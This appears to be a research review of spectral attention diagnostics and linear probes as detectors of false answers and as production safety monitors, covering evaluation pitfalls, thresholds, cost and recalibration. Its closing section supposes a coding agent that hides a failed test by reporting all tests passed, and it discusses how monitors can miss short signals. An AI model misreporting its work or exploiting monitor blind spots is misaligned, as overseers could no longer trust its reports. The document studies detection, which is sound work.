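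The proper procedure is to fix the polarity on one set of labelled answers and report the AUROC on another, even if it is below 0.5. Dahlem and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 labelled examples for each type of task. That may be too few for a weak detector. If its true AUROC is 0.60, a balanced sample of 50 would give the wrong polarity about 11% of the time, and a sample of 100 about 4%.

### Direction

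Some papers present spectra of attention matrices as measures of information flow, but many spectra are the same whichever way the information flows. Consider two heads with three tokens each, in a model without a causal mask:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the left-hand matrix, the first token reads from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. The right-hand matrix is its transpose, with rows and columns swapped, so every token reads in the opposite direction. All three singular values are 1 in both matrices.

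Dahlem and colleagues prove that a diagnostic cannot distinguish a pattern of attention from its reverse if it uses only the singular values of the attention matrix, or only the eigenvalues of the average of the matrix and its transpose. Reversing the pattern transposes the matrix, which changes neither the singular values nor that average.

They apply the theorem to several published detectors, including LapEigvals, but it does not cover LapEigvals as published. They describe LapEigvals as using a symmetrised graph, whereas Binkowski and colleagues (2025) do not symmetrise the attention matrix, so transposing it can change the detector's eigenvalues. For the three-token head used earlier to illustrate the method, the eigenvalues change from −0.233, −0.1 and 0 to 0, 0.2 and 0.033.

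| Diagnostic | What it uses | Same after transposing the attention matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention score | Each token's attention to itself | Yes |
| Conductance and $\sigma_2$ | Links between tokens, or singular values | Yes |
| Token-difference spectrum | Squares of the same singular values | Yes |
| LapEigvals | Attention received minus self-attention | No |
| Hidden score and EigenTrack | Token representations | The theorem does not apply |

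The theorem has limited practical importance for decoder-only models because the causal mask already fixes the direction, so a detector never has to recognise the reversed pattern. Measuring a matrix's asymmetry also added little. After length control, this measure scored 0.53 to 0.63 in most cases, with higher values for Pythia-160M and Flan-T5's decoder on HaluEval.

More importantly, a detector may be unable to tell whether the relevant passage reached the token that produces the answer. The theorem does not cover LapEigvals, but the two patterns of attention to "1867" showed earlier that LapEigvals can fail in this way. The same two patterns can be used to test any attention-based detector. If its output is the same for both, a high AUROC is not evidence that it measures whether the passage reached that token.

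### Labels

An AUROC also depends on who or what decided which answers were false. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap in wording between an answer and a reference answer. Janiak and colleagues labelled answers in two ways, first as false if their ROUGE-L score was below 0.3, and then according to the judgement of GPT-4o-mini. These are the AUROCs for Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, a set of search questions:

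| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |

The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, but that percentage is the drop divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

Answer length again explains part of the problem. A correct but wordy answer overlaps little with a short reference, and answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold whether or not they were true. A detector that responds to length will therefore agree with labels based on ROUGE-L.

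*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that when labelling errors share a cause with a detector's score, some methods gain and others lose, which makes their ranking misleading. In its tests on four models and four datasets, length did well as a detector when labels were based on wording but came last when the labels came from judge models. Errors unrelated to the score are less harmful because they pull AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. For example, if a random tenth of the labels in a balanced set were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74.

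Judge models agreed best with people on 450 human-labelled answers, but they make mistakes too. In the study by Janiak and colleagues, human annotators accepted as correct about 26% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini had called false. The sample deliberately included many cases on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the usual error rate is probably lower. The researchers also counted refusals as false answers, so a detector could score better by recognising "I don't know", which is not a confabulation. The evaluation is therefore worth repeating without refusals.

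Before relying on a judge, researchers should have people label a random sample of the same answers and check whether the judge's mistakes vary with answer length or the detector's score. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the detector, because its errors could affect the labels and the scores in the same way.

### Supplied answers and the model's own

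Dahlem and colleagues used forced scoring, in which the model reads an answer supplied by the dataset instead of writing one. This is convenient because every question comes with labelled answers. But it tests whether a model processes true and false text differently, whereas a detector in use has to identify errors in what the model itself writes.

A detector can score much higher on supplied answers than on answers the model writes itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a classifier called DRIFT on the changes in Llama 3.3 70B's representations between layers. On HaluEval, it had an AUROC of 0.96 with supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Their prompts with supplied answers contained both the correct answer and the false one, and a method that compared only the wording of the answers reached 0.98. DRIFT could therefore have learned features of the text instead of signs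 of confabulation. A spectral detector could learn from the same wording, although DRIFT is not one itself.

DRIFT scored 0.91 and EigenScore 0.50 on HaluBench, whose answers the researchers classify as freely generated. Their results on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, are harder to use because they write that no method scored above 0.57, but their results table lists one at 0.78.

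Binkowski and colleagues avoided this problem in 2025 by having each model answer the questions itself. Anyone who has only forced-scoring results for a detector should repeat the test on answers the monitored model wrote, and compare the detector with a baseline that uses only the text.

### New datasets and models

A trained detector can also learn peculiarities of one dataset, so testing it on held-out questions from the same dataset is not enough. In a separate experiment, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on the others. When trained on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on new HaluBench questions but only 0.48 to 0.60 on the other five datasets. Binkowski and colleagues found that LapEigvals also lost accuracy on datasets it had not been trained on, about as much as the other attention-based methods did. All of them transferred poorly to TruthfulQA.

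Combining answers from several models can inflate a detector's AUROC, much as combining long and short answers can. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a detector on answers from six models, whose rates of false answers ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. The AUROC was 0.924 for all the answers together but averaged 0.896 when calculated for each model separately. Part of the combined score came from telling the models apart, which doesn't help someone who monitors only one of them.

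The remedy is to calculate the AUROC for each model separately, then leave one model or dataset out of training and test on it. The layer, polarity and threshold should all come from the training data. *Grounding Probes* left models out in two ways, and neither clearly changed the score, which is better evidence of transfer than the high combined score.

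## Running a spectral diagnostic as a safety monitor

Suppose a spectral feature still predicts false answers after the checks for length, polarity and direction. To use it as a monitor, an operator has to compute it for every output and decide which values raise an alarm and how to respond. Serious failures are usually rare, so even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

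### Computing the feature

An operator who runs the model can read its internal states, but a customer who reaches it through an API usually can't. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by applying its detector to the attention of a proxy, a small open model that reads the context and another model's finished answer. This can reveal that the context doesn't support the answer, but it can't show that mixing broke down in the model that wrote the answer.

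Storing attention matrices is impractical for long inputs. For 10,000 tokens, 32 layers and 32 heads, the matrices have 10,000² × 32 × 32 entries, which take about 205 GB at two bytes per entry. That is more than twice the memory of the 94 GB graphics processor that Volodichev and colleagues used.

Fast attention code such as FlashAttention never stores the full attention matrices. It works through the keys and values in small blocks. For each token, it keeps only the highest score so far, the running sum of the exponentials and the running weighted sum of the values. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the sum of the exponentials to get the attention output. The individual weights exist only while the code is processing their block.

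Some statistics need little extra work. The code can add up the share of attention on the prompt, or the entropy of a row, as it goes. It also saves the logarithm of each row's sum of exponentials, $\ell_i$, from which one dot product per token recovers the diagonal:

$$\log\alpha_{ii}=s_{ii}-\ell_i$$

Column sums, which sink scores require, take more compute. They combine weights from different rows, and a row's total is available only after its last block, so the code has to compute all the attention scores a second time. LapEigvals needs only column sums and the diagonal, so it can also run without stored matrices. Singular values would require repeatedly multiplying vectors by the attention matrix, and each multiplication takes roughly another pass.

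Binkowski and colleagues had noted that SinkProbe would need specialised code, which Volodichev and colleagues wrote. With that code, computing the statistics for five published detectors, including SinkProbe, added 16% to the time Qwen3-8B took to process 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000 tokens. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the increases were about 170% and 6%, mostly because of a delay that doesn't depend on input length.

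The shortened versions of SinkProbe and the attention score save time by computing statistics only for the answer's tokens. The originals also average over the prompt, and Volodichev and colleagues have not tested whether the shortened versions detect errors equally well. A shortened version therefore needs its own validation, even if the original has been validated. The code also needs the complete answer, so a monitor can use it to withhold an answer but not to stop one during generation.

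Ettori's EigenTrack can monitor an answer as the model generates it because it uses hidden states instead of attention. One layer's hidden states for 10,000 tokens take only about 82 MB, at 4,096 entries per token and two bytes per entry.

The log for each output should include the feature values, the final score, the prompt and answer lengths, the versions of the model and attention code, and any later verdict on whether the answer was right. Per-head summaries are usually enough. The per-token statistics that Volodichev and colleagues extract take 22.5 KiB for each answer token, or about 11 MiB for a 500-token answer.

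### Choosing a threshold

The threshold should come from labelled outputs of the monitored model on the kind of task it will do in use. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) recommends 50 to 100 labelled examples for each setting, which is too few to set a strict threshold. Even with 1,000 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 1% means only about ten false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%.

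Measuring the detection rate requires failures, and a random sample may contain few of them. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50 failures. An operator can add failures from other sources, but then has to correct for failures being more common in the data than in use. For example, a well-calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers might give an output an 80% chance of being wrong, or odds of 4 to 1. In use, where right answers outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, the odds for the same output are 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4%.

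The same arithmetic determines how many alarms are real. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and flags 20% of correct outputs. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are failures, it produces 80 hits and 1,980 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 is real. This is not an especially weak detector. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is 0.88. A stricter threshold on the same detector gives:

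| False-alarm rate | Failures caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 1,980 |
| 5% | 52 | 495 |
| 1% | 26 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 10 |

The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged outputs. The loosest setting is useful for triage, since a reviewer who reads the 2,060 flagged outputs finds 80 failures, compared with about 21 in a random sample of the same size. If the system instead withholds every flagged answer, the failure rate among the answers users see falls from 1% to 0.25%, but users also lose a fifth of the correct answers. That might be acceptable for medical questions that a doctor can answer instead, but it would make a general assistant very frustrating.

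The best use of a flag is often to trigger a second check. If that check catches 90% of the failures sent to it and wrongly flags 2% of the correct outputs, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, then 72 correctly flagged failures and about 40 false alarms remain. No threshold in the table would justify an automatic penalty, such as suspending a user's account.

### Errors in tool calls

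Noël tested spectral features on tool calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software, for example to make a payment. The errors included invented function names and wrong parameter values. Llama 3.1 8B made 1,000 calls, 217 of them wrong, and a threshold on one layer's smoothness caught 213 of the errors.

Noël describes this as near-perfect detection, but only 23.6% of the flagged calls were wrong, so the monitor must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 errors, and 21.7% of the alarms would have been correct. The feature's AUROC was 0.541, barely better than guessing.

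Combinations of features did better. Five features gave an AUROC of 0.900 for Mistral 7B. At the reported threshold, the monitor caught 170 of 207 errors and flagged about 14% of valid calls, so it could be useful for triage.

Another reported result shows how much the share of correct alarms depends on the failure rate. On financial tasks, where 61.3% of Llama's calls were wrong, three features caught 86.1% of the errors, and 81.0% of the alarms were correct. These figures imply that the monitor flagged about 32% of the valid calls. If only 1% of calls were wrong and the monitor flagged the same shares of wrong and valid calls, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be correct.

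Ordinary software can catch some of these errors without a spectral monitor. It can compare each function name with the list of available tools and catch every invented one without false alarms. A statistical monitor is more useful for calls that are valid in form but wrong in content, such as a payment to the wrong person.

### Comparison with other monitors

The most useful comparison comes from Volodichev and colleagues, who trained several detectors on the same labelled answers. The hidden-state detector is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each number it reads from the model. The judges are nine models with 4 to 9 billion parameters that read the context and the answer and give a verdict. TRIVIA+ is a benchmark of answers based on source articles. These are the AUROCs with Qwen3-8B as the proxy:

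| What the detector uses | RAGTruth questions | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer's wording alone | 0.726 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Next-token probabilities | 0.765 | 0.680 | 0.703 |
| Seven cheap attention statistics | 0.856 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
| Hidden states | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.804 |
| Sink scores from every head | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.803 |
| Sink scores and hidden states | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.824 |
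| Best judge model | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |

Answer length can't explain most of the HaluBench result, because Volodichev and colleagues balanced the answers taken from HaluEval by length before training.

Sink scores did about as well as hidden states, and combining the two helped slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Measured by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, adding sink scores to hidden states gave a statistically significant improvement in only two of 12 cases (four proxy sizes on three benchmarks). The hidden-state probe used only one layer, compressed to 64 numbers, so a better probe might remove even this advantage. The judges had to reply with a single token and might do better if they could reason first.

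Repeated sampling takes much more compute because the model has to answer the same question several times. In the comparison by Viganò and colleagues, it didn't always beat their spectral detector. Average output entropy, which takes almost no compute, came close to the detector on questions.

A sensible order is to start with answer length and output entropy, then add a linear probe, and add spectral features only if they catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate. Each addition should also catch failures that the existing monitors miss.

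### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have reported on linear probes and similar methods in real deployments. These probes are meant to detect harmful requests or exchanges rather than false answers, and the main comparisons don't include spectral features. The reports are still the best evidence of what a working monitor needs.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests to carry out cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. To choose a threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the requests, which had a weighted error of 2.04%. When they sent Gemini only the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores, the error was lower than with either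 method alone, although the uncertainty was large.

Averaging scores over all tokens can hide a short signal in a long input, a problem that could also affect spectral monitors. A linear probe that averaged this way missed 99% of the attacks hidden in inputs of up to about a million tokens, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal, much as attention dispersion dilutes a relevant passage. A probe that used the highest scores instead missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. When Kramár and colleagues averaged over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest average, the probe missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless inputs. The attention score also averages over all tokens, so it could miss a short failure in a long text.

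*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's hidden states at every token and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

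Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe itself needs about 377,000 operations per token for 46 layers with vectors of 4,096 entries, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. They also found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier works well.

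Anthropic found that a monitor adding one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computation. A spectral feature that requires a second pass over the attention scores has to compete with these low-compute alternatives.

### Recalibration after an update

An update can leave a detector's AUROC unchanged but make its threshold unsuitable. Suppose it raises every score by half a standard deviation. The ranking of outputs stays the same, but a threshold that flagged 20% of correct outputs now flags 37%. In the earlier example, false alarms rise from 1,980 to about 3,600.

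*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for probes that detect harmful requests. In four model families, a probe trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two successors, even though the direction it was meant to detect had rotated by up to 35°. After a 35° rotation, projecting onto the old direction still captures 82% of a difference along the new one. But a threshold set on one dataset did not transfer to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

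Noël likewise found that thresholds for spectral features don't transfer between models or between very different sets of tools. Detection also got worse at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choice of tokens more random. An operator should therefore recalibrate after changing the model, the tools or the sampling settings.

Even a change of attention code can change a diagnostic's value. One such diagnostic is effective support, the number of tokens over which attention is effectively spread. Volodichev and colleagues compared their code with a version that stores the attention weights and rounds them to 16 bits. On short inputs, the two values of effective support differed by as much as 6.8, where typical values were about 12. Calibration and deployment should therefore use the same code at the same precision.

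After an update, the operator can run the old and new versions on a fixed set of labelled prompts and compare the distribution of scores, the polarity and the alarm rates. New labels are essential because the new model will give different answers and make different mistakes. Until the comparison is complete, a monitor that uses only the text is safer.

A new architecture may require the monitor to use a new feature. In a gated model like that of Qiu and colleagues, the first token receives little attention, so a monitor that raises an alarm when the sink is unusually strong might never raise one, and the operator could mistake the lack of alarms for safety. In gpt-oss, the code has to include the learned sink when it reconstructs the attention weights on real tokens. Most of Kimi K3's layers use linear attention, so they have no softmax weights to monitor.

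Sliding-window attention also limits what a monitor can measure, because the code by Volodichev and colleagues doesn't support it and produces no statistics for layers that use it.

### Harmful fine-tuning and deception

Sinks have also been useful in research on harmful fine-tuning, where harmful examples in a customer's training data weaken a model's refusals. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a model harmful prompts paired with either harmful answers or refusals. For each head, they define sink divergence as the average attention to the sink on harmful answers minus the average on refusals.

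During fine-tuning, Surgery penalizes every head whose divergence is positive. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe responses to 27.6% of new malicious instructions after ordinary fine-tuning, 14.8% with the best of six other defences, and 8.9% with Surgery. Accuracy on the intended mathematics task was 64.7% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.5% with Surgery.

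This evidence supports a training method but doesn't show that sink divergence would work as a monitor. In the paper's example, the number of heads with positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the data rose from zero to half. Harmless fine-tuning might cause a shift of the same size. To test sink divergence as a warning sign, researchers would need to measure it after many harmful and harmless fine-tuning jobs and see whether it distinguishes them.

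The causal evidence is also unclear. According to the caption of one figure, disabling heads with positive divergence makes the model less harmful, but according to the text describing the same figure, it makes the model more harmful.

The published tests of LapEigvals, SinkProbe, SAUQ and Noël's tool-call monitor concern mistakes, and a high score on mistakes doesn't show that a detector would catch deliberate deception. Suppose a coding agent sees that a test has failed and reports that all tests passed. To lie convincingly, it has to read the result correctly, keep track of what the user believes and write a plausible report. All of this requires information to reach the right tokens, which severe collapse would make harder, so attention may work just as well as it does in an honest report.

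A spectral feature might still respond to a lie for other reasons. For example, a model that is hiding something may use different heads, or the feature may respond to the false statement itself, as the attention score did when Llama read errors it had not written.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by collecting cases in which an agent writes the same sentence, "All tests passed", for three different reasons: the tests passed, the agent misread a failure, or it recognised the failure and hid it. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning or its answers to follow-up questions, to distinguish the misreadings from the lies. A detector that flagged the misreadings but not the lies could help catch mistakes but would not protect against deception.
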